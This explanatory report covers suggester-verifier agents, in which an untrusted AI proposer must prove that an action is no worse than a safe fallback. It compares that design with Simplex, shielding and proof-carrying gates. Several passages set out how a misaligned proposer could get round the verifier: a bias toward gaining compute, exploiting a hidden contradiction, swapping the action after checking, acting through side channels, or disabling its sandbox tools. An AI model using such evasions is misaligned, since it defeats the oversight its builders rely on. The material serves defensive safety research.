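# Suggester-verifier agents: an untrusted proposer checked by a small proof verifier

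## What is a suggester-verifier agent?

A suggester-verifier agent is a theoretical design for an AI system that can use proposals from a component its builders do not fully trust. One program, made as capable as possible, proposes an action together with a formal proof that the action is at least as good as a safe default. A second, much simpler program checks the proof. The agent carries out the proposed action if the proof is valid and takes the default action if the proof is faulty or missing.

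Fallenstein and Soares (2014) described the design in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe. They call the first program the suggester, or proposer in this report, and the second the verifier. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, a talk on the same architecture, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) described the proposer as "sophisticated, untrusted code" and the verifier as "simple, trustworthy code". The design assumes that checking a proof is so much easier than inventing one that the verifier can stay simple however clever the proposer becomes.

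### Observations, actions and expected utility

An agent that runs a water pumping station might learn from its sensors that a pump has started to vibrate. That report is an observation, and the agent's response, such as leaving the pump alone or replacing a worn seal, is an action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent could make. Fallenstein and Soares use a minimal formal version, in which the agent makes a single observation o from a finite set O and takes a single action a from a finite set A. Its policy is a function from O to A.

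The agent makes a single choice, but that choice can shape its future because an action includes both what the agent does to the world and the state in which it leaves its own software. Replacing the seal and keeping the present program is a different action from replacing the seal and installing a new program. The agent therefore chooses whether to rewrite itself in the same way it chooses any other action. The idea builds on work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who model an agent as part of its environment. Older formal models, such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, place the agent outside the world it acts on and assume that its later versions will keep choosing well. In Orseau and Ring's model, a later version is part of the world, and the agent needs a reason to believe that it will behave well.

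The agent compares actions by their expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that the vibrating pump, left alone, has an even chance of lasting until an engineer arrives, and that the outcome is worth 0.90 if it lasts and 0.10 if it fails. Waiting then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50. If replacing the seal works four times in five, with an outcome worth 0.85 when it works and 0.10 when it does not, its expected utility is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70. Replacing the seal therefore ranks higher, although it could still turn out worse than waiting if the new seal tears, because expected utility ranks actions by what the agent can foresee.

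Fallenstein and Soares write EU(o, a) for the expected utility of taking action a after observing o, on a scale from 0 to 1. This function encodes nearly everything the agent believes about its environment and everything it is supposed to care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states the usual rule in decision theory, which is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. A suggester-verifier agent requires only that the action be no worse, in expectation, than the default.

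### Proofs that a small program can check

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. Fallenstein and Soares call theirs T and give ZFC as an example. ZFC is the standard set of axioms for set theory, and it is enough for almost all of ordinary mathematics. A proof in T is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. The last formula is the theorem.

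A checker can verify a proof without any information about its subject, its author or the author's motives. Suppose a toy theory about the pump has two axioms, "the seal is new" and "if the seal is new, the pump will hold", and one rule, which allows the step from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". A proof that the pump will hold has three lines, the two axioms and then the conclusion. The checker looks up the first two lines in the list of axioms and compares the shape of the third with the rule. Richer theories can be checked in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that a formal system must by definition come with a mechanical way to recognise an axiom and a correct use of a rule, so a machine can always settle whether a given finite list of formulas is a proof.

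Finding such a list is harder than checking it. In *Gödel's Proof*, the philosopher Peter Suber warns against confusing a test for being a proof with a test for being a theorem; theories strong enough for arithmetic have the first but usually lack the second. A program could in principle write out every finite list of formulas, shortest first, and check each in turn. It would eventually find any proof that exists, but this could take impractically long, and for a statement with no proof the search would never end. Finding proofs faster takes ingenuity, which the proposer is meant to supply.

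The checker in the toy example would accept the three-line proof even if the seal were ten years old. The fault would then be in the axioms, because the one about the seal would be false. A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. An inconsistent theory is useless for screening proposals, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so every proposal would have a proof. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, because the toy theory with its false axiom is consistent but still proves something false. People also call a checker sound when it accepts only real proofs. A sound checker with a false axiom lets through false theorems, and a buggy checker can let them through even when every axiom is true.

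The 2014 design puts beliefs about pumps and seals in the definition of EU rather than adding them as axioms. If T is ZFC, the soundness of T is a question about set theory. Whether EU describes the actual pumping station is a separate question that checking proofs in ZFC cannot answer.

### The algorithm

Besides its proposer and verifier the agent has a fallback policy, which supplies a default action, fallback(o), for every observation o. The proposer is a deterministic program that takes o and returns either an error value or an action a with a purported proof of the statement

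EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).

Fallenstein and Soares call a statement of this form a target theorem. The term comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite pays, is a close relative of their agent. The whole procedure is short:

1. Observe o and look up the default action d = fallback(o).
2. Run the proposer on o. It returns an error value, or an action a and a purported proof p.
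3. If p is a valid proof in T of "EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, d)", take action a.
4. In every other case, take action d.

Kumar and Fallenstein's version differs only in that the proposer also receives the default action as input. As long as the theorems of T are true and the verifier works, the agent's action is never worse in expectation than the default, because the agent takes either the default or an action with a proof that it is at least as good in expectation.

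Step 3 requires the last line of the proof to be the target theorem for this observation and this action. A valid proof about a different action or an earlier observation does not count. The action only has to be at least as good as the default, even if a third option might be better than both.

Three things in this procedure have to run as programs: the proposer, the fallback policy and the checker. EU does not. Fallenstein and Soares are explicit that nobody need ever evaluate the function for a particular observation and action; it is enough for the agent to have a definition of it in the language of set theory. This matters because the expected utility of an action in any rich model of the world is a sum over a vast number of possible situations, and no computer could add it up. A comparison between two such sums can still be easy. Write the definition as

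EU(o, a) = Σ P(w | o) · u(w, a),

where w ranges over the possible states of the world, P(w | o) is the probability of w given the observation, and u(w, a) is the utility of taking action a in w. Suppose that T proves u(w, a) ≥ u(w, d) for every w, perhaps because a is the same as d except that it removes one hazard at no cost. Probabilities are never negative, so multiplying both sides by P(w | o) and adding over all w gives the target theorem. The proof may fill half a page, and it uses not a single value of P.

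### Four proposals for one pump

Suppose the agent at the pumping station can take four actions when the pump begins to vibrate. It can wait for the engineer, which is the fallback. It can repair the pump by replacing the seal. It can rebuild the station's control system, which would fix the vibration and much else. Or it can divert part of the load to a neighbouring pump, which would ease the strain a little and free computing time for the proposer. Suppose also that something went wrong in training, so the proposer tends to favour actions that give it more computing time.

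| Action | Expected utility | Is there a proof that it is at least as good as waiting? | What the agent does if the proposer submits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.50 | Yes, trivially | Waits |
| Repair | 0.70 | Yes | Repairs |
| Rebuild | 0.90 | True, but no proof within reach | Waits |
| Divert | 0.51 | Yes | Diverts |

The numbers are there for the reader. The verifier never receives them, and the proposer does not need their exact values. If p is the chance that a new seal works, repairing has an expected utility of 0.85p + 0.10(1 − p), or 0.10 + 0.75p. The true value of p is 0.8, but a proof that p is at least 0.6 is enough to give repairing a lower bound of 0.55. Together with a proof that waiting is worth no more than 0.50, this bound gives the target theorem.

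Rebuilding is the best of the four options, and an agent that could calculate every expected utility would choose it. But a new control system interacts with everything else in the station, so a proof that rebuilding beats waiting may be too long for any search to find. There may also be no proof, since a theory like ZFC leaves some true statements unprovable. In either case, if the proposer submits rebuilding with an invalid proof, or gives up and returns the error value, the agent waits, and expected utility is 0.40 lower than it would be with rebuilding. A proposer trying to help the station would instead submit the repair, which it can prove is better than waiting, for a gain of 0.20.

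The verifier accepts diverting because the proof is valid: diverting leaves the station better off than waiting by 0.01. The verifier has no basis for requiring the repair instead, because the proposer submitted one action and the target theorem compares that action only with waiting. The "acceptable set" in a given situation is all the proposals for which someone could supply a valid proof of the target theorem. For the vibrating pump, it contains waiting, repairing and diverting. The proposer chooses which of these the agent does, and the verifier only ensures that the choice is in the set.

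### Why build an agent this way?

One motive comes from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wanted a machine that could improve itself radically without losing its original goals. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) presented an architecture for this that was meant to be "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive". Fallenstein and Soares use their agent's proposer to meet the first aim and its fallback policy to meet the second. They observe that nobody can write down a fallback policy that solves the world's most pressing problems, but "do nothing" is easy to write down and at least unlikely to destroy the world. The builders then pick a proposer that they have reason to hope will do well.

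Goertzel's own approach did not require a proof for every action. *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010), an early sketch on his blog, describes a fixed program that searches for better versions of the agent's working program, predicts what each would lead to, and adopts the one whose predicted results are rated best by a goal evaluator outside the system. He conjectured that a single theorem about the whole arrangement would show that it keeps its structure and goals, provided that the evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware, but he had only part of a proof. An arrangement like this will adopt a bad program if the predictor is wrong about it, whereas the 2014 design requires a proof about each proposal. Goertzel thought the really hard problem was building an evaluator that keeps to the spirit of the goals as the world changes. The suggester-verifier agent has the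 same problem, since someone still has to write the definition of EU.

The other motive comes from the Vingean principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, which holds that in domains too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, argues for it using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not predict its exact moves. But they knew it would try to win, and Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* notes that they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

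A reader objects in a comment under the first of these entries that a patient person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its calculations on paper. This is true, so the principle applies only to reasoners who are short of time. But working through the calculations is the same as running the program, so it gives no advance knowledge to someone who must decide whether to switch the program on.

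An AI system that designs its own successor has to make that decision. MIRI's *New report*, the announcement of a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Soares, concludes that such a system must reason about its successor in abstract terms, because if it could foresee the successor's actions in detail it would already be as smart. The system cannot list everything its successor will observe and do, but it may be able to prove that for every observation the successor could make, its action will meet some standard. Formal proof suits this task because a short proof can cover more cases than anyone could check one by one. Kumar and Fallenstein add that the same kind of reasoning is needed between peers, when one AI system has to rely on another that is more powerful. The builders of a suggester-verifier agent are in the same position, because they do not know what the proposer will propose but want to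 be able to say something about every proposal the agent will ever act on.

When the proposal is to install a successor that relies on the same theory T, the proof runs into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a theory can establish that its own proofs are trustworthy. The 2014 paper used the suggester-verifier agent to study this problem, not as a blueprint. It calls the assumption that an agent reasons about its environment through formal logic unrealistic, but defends it as a starting point because logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and because similar difficulties were expected in agents that do not use proofs. A self-improving system will probably need some form of logic whenever it requires very high confidence in a property of its next version. Later work has partly moved away from proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead studies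 agents that maximise expected utility.

### From model to working code

Ramana Kumar, a specialist in verified software, tried to find out how hard it would be to build a suggester-verifier agent. He had a small grant from the Future of Life Institute. According to the grant summary, Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, the aim was a self-improving agent that changes itself only when it knows that the change is an improvement. The task was to write a program for a robot in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. The program had to be able to replace itself with a provably safe program of the same architecture. By 2017 Kumar and Fallenstein had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the agent and part of a proof that the design was correct. The estimate for finishing was four person-years,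 on top of more than 25 already put into the underlying tools. One difficulty was that, although EU need only be defined, the definition has to be available inside the proof. Every proof the proposer handed over would therefore have needed its own formal copy of Botworld and of the utility function on Botworld's games, and the time their software took grew faster than the number of definitions.

The same division of labour has since returned for a different reason. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) considers programming systems that can modify their own rules while they run, a feature that language designers largely gave up on because nobody could reason about the results. Amin argues that proof checkers have since become practical at scale, and that language models can now write both a modification and a proof that it is safe. Her pattern has a system to be modified,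 a small trusted gate, and a proposer, which may be a person, a search procedure or a language model. The gate in her main example checks proofs in Lean, a widely used theorem prover, and allows a change to add new behaviour but not to alter any existing behaviour.

One proposed change made expressions that begin with a number, such as (2 3 4), mean multiplication. It came with a valid proof, and the gate accepted it. (2 3 4) now evaluates to 24, and (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. Another proposed change would have doubled every numerical result. No proof that it preserves existing behaviour can exist, because (+ 1 2) would then evaluate to 6, and the gate rejected it before it could affect the running system. Amin's standard does not involve expected utility, and leaving the interpreter unchanged serves as the fallback action.

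## Why is it enough to trust the verifier?

The builders of a suggester-verifier agent can prove its guarantee from the last two steps of the algorithm. Fix an observation o with default action d. There are two cases:

1. The agent takes the default action. Its expected utility is then EU(o, d), exactly that of the default.
2. The agent takes a proposed action a. It does this only if the verifier has accepted a proof in T of "EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, d)". If the verifier accepts only real proofs, this statement is a theorem of T, and if the theorems of T are true, the inequality holds.

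In both cases the agent's action has at least the expected utility of the default. This holds for every observation o, so it also holds on average over all observations, however likely each one is.

Neither case depends on how the proposer found the action a or why it submitted it. The proposer could be a careful mathematician, a random text generator or a program designed to flood the pumping station. It controls which case applies and, in the second case, which action the agent takes, but the inequality holds in both cases.

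Recent systems for controlling AI agents use the same kind of argument. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a gate that lets an AI agent make a payment or a booking only if the agent supplies a proof that the action follows an agreed set of rules. Its main theorem covers every possible sequence of requests and proofs, and the paper notes that the argument "makes no assumption about how requests or proofs are produced".

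*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar arrangement on household batteries and power plants. An untrusted program drafts several control steps, a trusted program simulates them and stops at the first that would break a hard limit, and a trusted solver takes over when no drafted step is acceptable. One adversary in the tests knew exactly how the verifier worked and replanned at every step to cause as many violations as it could. Every episode broke a limit when its plans ran directly, but none did with the verifier in place, because the solver ended up choosing every action. This verifier runs simulations instead of checking formal proofs, but the same argument by cases applies.

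### What the argument does use

The argument depends on six assumptions: the theorems of T are true, the checker is correct, EU means what its authors intended, the agent can carry out the fallback action, the agent does exactly what the theorem names, and the proposer affects the world only through its output. The guarantee can fail if any of them is false.

If T contains a hidden contradiction, a proposer that finds it can get any action accepted, even draining the reservoir. Not every theorem of T has to be true, though. A false theorem about infinite sets does no harm unless it leads to a false target theorem. If a finite calculation gives the value of EU(o, a), T only has to be consistent. ZFC can prove the result of any finite calculation, so if draining were worse than waiting, ZFC would prove that, and if ZFC is consistent, it could not also prove the opposite. Consistency is not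 enough in general when no finite calculation settles the comparison.

A correct checker has to give the right answer for every text it might receive, including text written to confuse it, and the code around it has to act on that answer. If a programmer swaps two branches, the agent will carry out exactly the proposals that the verifier rejects. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a fault of this kind. AI agents wrote checkers for the answers of automated solvers, along with machine-checked proofs that the checkers were correct. Philipp tested the verification with deliberately altered programs, and one with swapped exit calls still passed, although it printed "verified" every time it rejected something. The proof had covered the checking but not the code that reported the result. Philipp then extended the proof to that code, so that such a program no longer passes.

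The verifier must also control which theorem is to be proved, because a proposer that could choose the statement could submit a valid proof that 1 = 1. In *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system in which language models help write proofs about the timing of real-time software, the developers store a copy of the file with the target statement before the model starts work. Their trusted base includes the kernel and compiler of the theorem prover Rocq, the proof commands they allow, the libraries, a plugin and their own auditing script. A "small" verifier can therefore depend on a fair amount of software, and real proof checkers have bugs.

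The third requirement concerns the definition of EU. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, writes it out as

EU(o, a) = E[U | O = o, do(A := a)],

which is the expected value of the utility U, given the observation o, if the agent sets its action to a. The "do" separates the effects of an action from the circumstances in which people usually take it. Suppose the station's engineers used to divert load only from pumps that sounded almost healthy. Those pumps mostly did well afterwards, so a definition of EU based on the station's records would make diverting look better than it is. The proposer could then give a valid proof that diverting beats waiting for a badly damaged pump, when in fact it is worse. A definition can also simply leave things out, as in a test by Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, where machine-checked conditions blocked only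 67% of the unsafe actions injected because the written conditions did not cover the rest.

The fallback must be something the agent can do. If the fallback is to wait for the engineer and the engineer has left the company, an agent without a proof will do something the theorem doesn't cover. Zhou and colleagues' first assumption is that the trusted solver has an acceptable action available in every state the system can reach. Keeping one available can take planning. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs cloud computing jobs within a budget. The safe response to trouble is to stop the jobs, but stopping takes time, and the jobs cost money until they stop. If the budget is 100 euros, the jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute and stopping them can take 10 minutes, the rules have to reserve 20 euros for stopping. The system must therefore begin stopping the jobs before the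 bill passes 80 euros, and the agent may not spend the reserve on anything else.

The agent must also carry out exactly the action described in the theorem. Otherwise, a proposer could submit a valid proof about diverting a tenth of the load, then change the figure to nine tenths after the verifier has checked the proof. Ciliberto and colleagues note that such a swap defeats the guarantee even if the verifier is sound. In their design, an accepted proof authorises one use of one tool with one particular input.

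The design also deals with delay, since a pump can get worse while the verifier is checking a proof about it. A trusted controller keeps running in the meantime, and the proof has to show that the action would still be safe after up to n of the controller's steps. If more than n steps pass, the request expires.

Even the right command can fail to have its intended effect. Soares at first requires an agent to prove that installing a new program will certainly succeed. This is too strict, because a hardware fault, a cosmic ray or another agent could interfere, so Soares then lets the proof account for the chance of failure and how bad failure would be. The builders of the pumping station could do the same by treating "send the command to close the valve" as the action. EU then includes the chance that the valve sticks.

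Finally, the proposer must have no other way to affect the world. If it runs on the computer that controls the valves, it can submit a harmless proposal with a valid proof and open a valve itself while the verifier is busy. Ciliberto and colleagues consider adding such side actions to the formal model, but if these could break the rules at any moment, no proposal would have a proof of safety and the system would never do anything useful. They recommend running the agent in a sandbox, with no network access except perhaps to its model provider, and keeping passwords and payment credentials on the other side of the gate.

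Meeting this requirement may be harder in practice than building a correct checker. When Philipp planted defects to test the whole system, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the tools meant to control what the AI agents could change had six gaps. Philipp fixed the gaps, but those tools still run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent could deliberately disable them.

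### How much self-trust remains

If an agent has no verifier and acts on whatever its whole reasoning system concludes, anyone who relies on it, including an earlier version of the agent, needs a reason to believe those conclusions. The conclusions may come from learned models, rules of thumb, old memories and long chains of inference. LessWrong's *tiling agents*, an entry on agents that create similar agents, describes this kind of trust for agents that reason in formal logic. One agent trusts later agents if it can prove that their conclusions will be true.

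A suggester-verifier agent needs much less. Its proposer can be wrong about pumps, probability and its own abilities without affecting the guarantee. What remains of self-trust is a single claim:

For every observation o, action a and text p, if the checker accepts p as a proof of "EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))", then EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)).

This claim has two parts. The first is that the checker accepts only valid proofs in T. Because the checker is a short program, programmers can test or prove this. The second is that T proves no false statement of this particular form, which debugging cannot establish. Mathematicians believe this of ZFC because its axioms seem true to them and because nobody has found a contradiction in about a century of use.

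The builders can also replace the proposer without repeating the argument. Zhou and colleagues tried a simple forecast, trained policies and six language models as the proposer. One 12-billion-parameter language model broke the battery's limits in 98% of episodes when its actions went straight to the battery. With the verifier in place, none of the proposers caused a violation.

### What the guarantee leaves open

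The guarantee is only relative to the agent's fallback, so it is nearly worthless when the fallback is bad. If the pump is on fire and the fallback is still to wait, with an expected utility of 0.02, the verifier will accept any action proven to be worth at least 0.02. The cost guarantee in Zhou and colleagues' system has the same limitation. It bounds how far the system's cost can exceed the cost of using the trusted solver at every step, so if the solver's plans are wasteful, the system's plans may be too.

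The guarantee also concerns expected utility, so an action the verifier accepts can still carry a small chance of disaster. In the pump example, waiting has an expected utility of 0.50, and its worst outcome is worth 0.10. Suppose running the pump at double speed has a 99% chance of an outcome worth 0.52 and a 1% chance of flooding the station, which is worth 0. Its expected utility is 0.99 × 0.52, or about 0.515, so the verifier will accept it if the proposer can prove that this is higher than the expected utility of waiting. A company that does this at a hundred stations should expect about one flood. If that is unacceptable, the builders have to give floods a much lower utility relative to everything else, or require a different theorem. Ciliberto and colleagues did the latter, requiring proofs that the rules hold at every moment and in every case their model allows, however unlikely.

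Neither kind of guarantee ensures that the agent will achieve anything. An agent whose proposer returns an error every time still meets the 2014 guarantee. Ciliberto and colleagues likewise do not prove that an agent asked to arrange a trip will ever book one. Expecting more than the fallback requires evidence about the proposer, which neither guarantee includes.

People make the argument by cases about the agent from outside the theory T. Fallenstein and Soares say they gave it in "our informal metalanguage", meaning ordinary mathematical prose about T. In the second case, the argument goes from "T proves the inequality" to "the inequality is true". This step uses the builders' belief that T is sound, which is not one of T's axioms. The argument can give the builders a reason to switch the agent on, but the agent itself can only use proofs in T. To approve a successor by the same argument,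 it would have to prove in T that the successor's verifier is trustworthy, and whether it can do so is a separate question.

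## What should the agent do when no proof arrives?

When the proposer stalls, fails or submits a faulty proof, the agent takes its default action, which may happen thousands of times over a long run. The guarantee is only relative to the fallback policy that picks the default action, so the builders have to choose that policy about as carefully as if the agent had no proposer.

Nobody can predict how long a proof search will take, so the agent needs a time limit and must always have a default action ready when it expires. If a car at 100 km/h takes three seconds to compute a manoeuvre, the manoeuvre is planned for a place the car left 83 metres ago. The default must be acceptable in every state the agent can reach, including those the builders did not anticipate. Actions the verifier accepted earlier must also not have made the default worse, which builders can easily miss because each acceptance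 may look harmless by itself.

### How an accepted action can ruin the next fallback

Suppose the pumping station has a failing main pump and a smaller standby pump, and the fallback policy is to run the standby. A day on the standby is worth 0.60. On Monday the proposer suggests moving the standby's seal to the main pump. The seal is the wrong size and will last one day, but the main pump runs well that day, which is worth 0.80. On Tuesday the proposer returns an error. The agent starts the standby, which now has no seal, and the day is worth 0.10.

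| | Monday | Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback on both days | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Seal moved on Monday, fallback on Tuesday | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If the target theorem covers each day separately, the agent meets its guarantee on both days. On Monday, moving the seal is better than using the standby, and on Tuesday the agent takes the fallback, so it does no worse than the fallback. Yet the agent ends up 0.30 worse off than it would have been without a proposer.

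A target theorem about the whole future prevents this. Write u(s, a) for the utility of the present step when the agent takes action a in state s, and F(s) for the total expected utility of following the fallback policy from s to the end. The verifier then requires a proof of

u(s, a) + F(s′) ≥ F(s),

where s′ is the state that a leads to. For the seal, the left side is 0.80 + 0.10 = 0.90 and the right side is 1.20. The statement is false, so a sound theory has no proof of it.

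This condition also ensures that, over the whole run, the agent does at least as well in expectation as if it had followed the fallback from the beginning. When the agent takes the default action, the two sides are equal by the definition of F. When it takes an accepted action, the left side is at least as large. So at every step the agent's expected gain is at least F(s) − F(s′). When we add up the steps, the intermediate values of F cancel. F is zero once the run is over, so the expected total is at least F(start).

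The 2014 design already has this longer view, because EU(o, a) includes what happens after the action. When an action would leave the agent with a new fallback policy, Fallenstein and Soares assume a proof that following the new fallback at the next step would be at least as good, in expectation, as taking the old default now. In a variant that separates utility by time step, they require a proof of

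Σ γₜ · EU(o, a, t) ≥ Σ γₜ · EU(o, fallback(o), t),

where t runs over all future steps and the discount factors γₜ have a finite sum. A dry station on Tuesday then counts against Monday's proposal, as long as the discount on Tuesday is not too steep. The price is a harder proof. The left side depends on what the agent will really do on Tuesday, so the proposer has to prove something about the agent's own later choices.

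### Is it safe to do nothing?

Fallenstein and Soares start from the fallback "do nothing". This is sensible for an agent that is not yet in charge of anything, since its inaction leaves the world much as it would have been, but it is a poor choice once other things depend on the agent. A driverless car that stops adjusting its steering and throttle will run off the road at the next bend, and a ventilator cannot stop breathing for an anaesthetised patient while a verifier checks a proof.

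In such cases it may be unclear what doing nothing means. For a drug infusion device, it could mean keeping the present rate or stopping the flow. Stopping may kill a patient who depends on the drug, and continuing may kill one who is reacting badly to it. Somebody with medical knowledge has to decide which the device should do and when, and this fallback policy needs its own justification.

### Raising the floor

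The proposer can suggest a new fallback policy, like any other change to the agent's software, and try to prove that the change is good enough. The natural choice is the last policy that the verifier accepted, which then sets the minimum for later proposals. If the pumping station starts with waiting, at 0.50, and then adopts a policy of replacing worn seals, at 0.70, later proposals have to match 0.70, so diverting the load, at 0.51, no longer passes.

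But proofs get harder as the fallback improves. To show that an action is at least as good as the fallback, the proposer needs an upper bound on the fallback's value. A few facts about the pump may be enough to show that waiting is worth no more than 0.50, but bounding the value of a complicated policy means analysing everything that policy might do. The extreme case is a fallback of carrying on as the same kind of proof-checking agent, as in the Gödel machine. Fallenstein and Soares expect that a proposer would then find it very difficult ever to prove a target theorem.

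Because the comparison averages over the agent's possible next observations, it can also approve a new fallback that is much worse for some of them. Suppose the old fallback is worth 0.50 whatever the sensors report, and the new one is worth 0.80 in nine cases out of ten and 0.05 in the tenth. The new one averages 0.725 and passes, but in the tenth case an agent without a proof now uses a fallback worth 0.05 instead of 0.50. The builders could require the new fallback to be no worse for any observation, though fewer improvements would then qualify. They would probably also want to keep the original fallback where only people can invoke it, because if the definition of EU was wrong when the agent adopted the new one, the agent will return to a bad policy every time a proof fails.

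### Simplex: switch while the simple controller can still cope

Control engineers arrived at a similar design because sophisticated controllers often perform better than simple ones but are too complicated to verify. In 2001 Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller normally runs the machine and a simple, rigorously checked one takes over when necessary. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, Foo cites the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a sophisticated new controller and a secondary one based on the older 747.

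For example, suppose programmers can verify bubble sort, which is slow, but not quicksort, which is fast. They can run quicksort and pass its output to bubble sort. If the list is already in order, bubble sort confirms this in one pass. If not, bubble sort slowly finishes sorting it. Either way, the list ends up correctly sorted, provided that quicksort cannot drop or alter items.

A machine is harder to recover than a list, because the simple controller has to take over early enough. Each machine has physical and safety limits, such as a maximum engine speed. In Simplex, the decision logic hands over control before the machine leaves its recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the simple controller can take over, stay within every limit and bring the machine back to its intended state. Switching only when the machine reaches a limit can be too late, and Foo compares it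 to stopping a car just before it hits a wall.

A car driving towards a wall at speed v, with brakes that decelerate it at b, needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 20 metres per second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. If the decision logic checks the car ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the logic should switch to braking at about 42 metres, or a little sooner if the unverified controller might be accelerating. At the same speed but 10 metres from the wall, no controller can stop the car in time, even though it has not yet broken any limit.

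Most machines need more than two numbers to describe their state. Sha's method finds a function, similar to stored energy, that keeps falling while the simple controller is running. The states where this function is below a fixed level form an ellipsoid that the simple controller never leaves, and engineers compute the largest such ellipsoid that fits inside the limits. Yang, Islam and colleagues use a different kind of mathematical certificate to find the region in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. The region has the same role as F in the pump example, since both are used to judge an untrusted action by the state in which it leaves the fallback.

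All of this analysis assumes that the machine behaves as the engineers described it. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine behaves, so that the original design no longer works. If worn brakes slow the car at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 80 metres to stop, and switching at 42 metres is too late.

### Shielding: work out the safe actions in advance

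In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and some trials may be dangerous. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues put a "shield" between the learner and its environment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They build the shield by treating a safety rule and a rough model of the environment as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows. The winning region W is the set of states from which the system can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

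The shield lets an action through if the next state is certain to be in W. Otherwise it substitutes one that keeps the system in W. By definition, every state in W has at least one such action, so a system that starts in W always has a fallback. This is proved for the model, whereas many other designs have to assume it.

The worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it may be closed, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Closing it can drain 3 litres, so when the level is low the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4. Between those levels, the learner, which is trained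 to save energy on heating, controls the valve freely.

The learner never submits a proof, because the shield's builders have done the reasoning beforehand. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a software tool that follows the same pattern, computing the shield once, before training starts. The learner therefore doesn't have to wait for a proof before acting, but somebody has to solve the whole game first, and even the water tank produces a game with 602 states. A proposer that supplies its own proofs could in principle handle situations that nobody had enumerated.

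The shield also depends on the accuracy of the rough model. It has to work only in environments that fit the model, so Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour that the model rules out as a win for the system. If the inflow is really 3 litres a second, the shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, which can overfill the tank in three seconds.

### Charging a proposal for the fallback's later costs

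The battery and power plant system that Zhou and colleagues tested falls back on a trusted solver, which is slow but finds a good action. Their safety proposition is that the system never breaks a hard limit, whatever the source of the drafts. It assumes that the solver always has an acceptable action. The verifier checks that each step respects the limits, but it doesn't check that the solver will have an acceptable action afterwards. If a permitted step could lead to a state where the solver has none, the assumption would be false and the proposition would no longer apply. Builders have to rule out such dead ends separately for each system, for example by computing a recoverable region.

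For costs, the system does look ahead. Let V(s) be what the solver would spend from state s to the end of the run. The system accepts a drafted sequence that costs g and ends in state s′ only if

g + V(s′) ≤ V(s) + τ · |V(s)|,

where τ is a small tolerance. This is the pump station's condition, with costs in place of utilities. If V(s) is 100 and τ is 0.04, a draft that costs 30 passes only if the solver could finish from there for 74 or less.

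The battery experiments indicate how much the cost condition matters. Over 100 runs with drafts based on a simple forecast, a version that checked only the hard limits never broke one, but it cost 44.5% more on average than using the solver at every step. Each draft was permissible but left the solver in a worse position, as moving the seal did. Adding the cost condition cut the excess to 0.6%, and the system still avoided 60% of the solver calls. A stricter version allowed for errors in V, which the system estimates with a neural network. It cut the excess to 0.02% but avoided only 37% of the calls. Errors in V can raise costs, but they cannot cause a violation, because the check on the hard limits does not use V.

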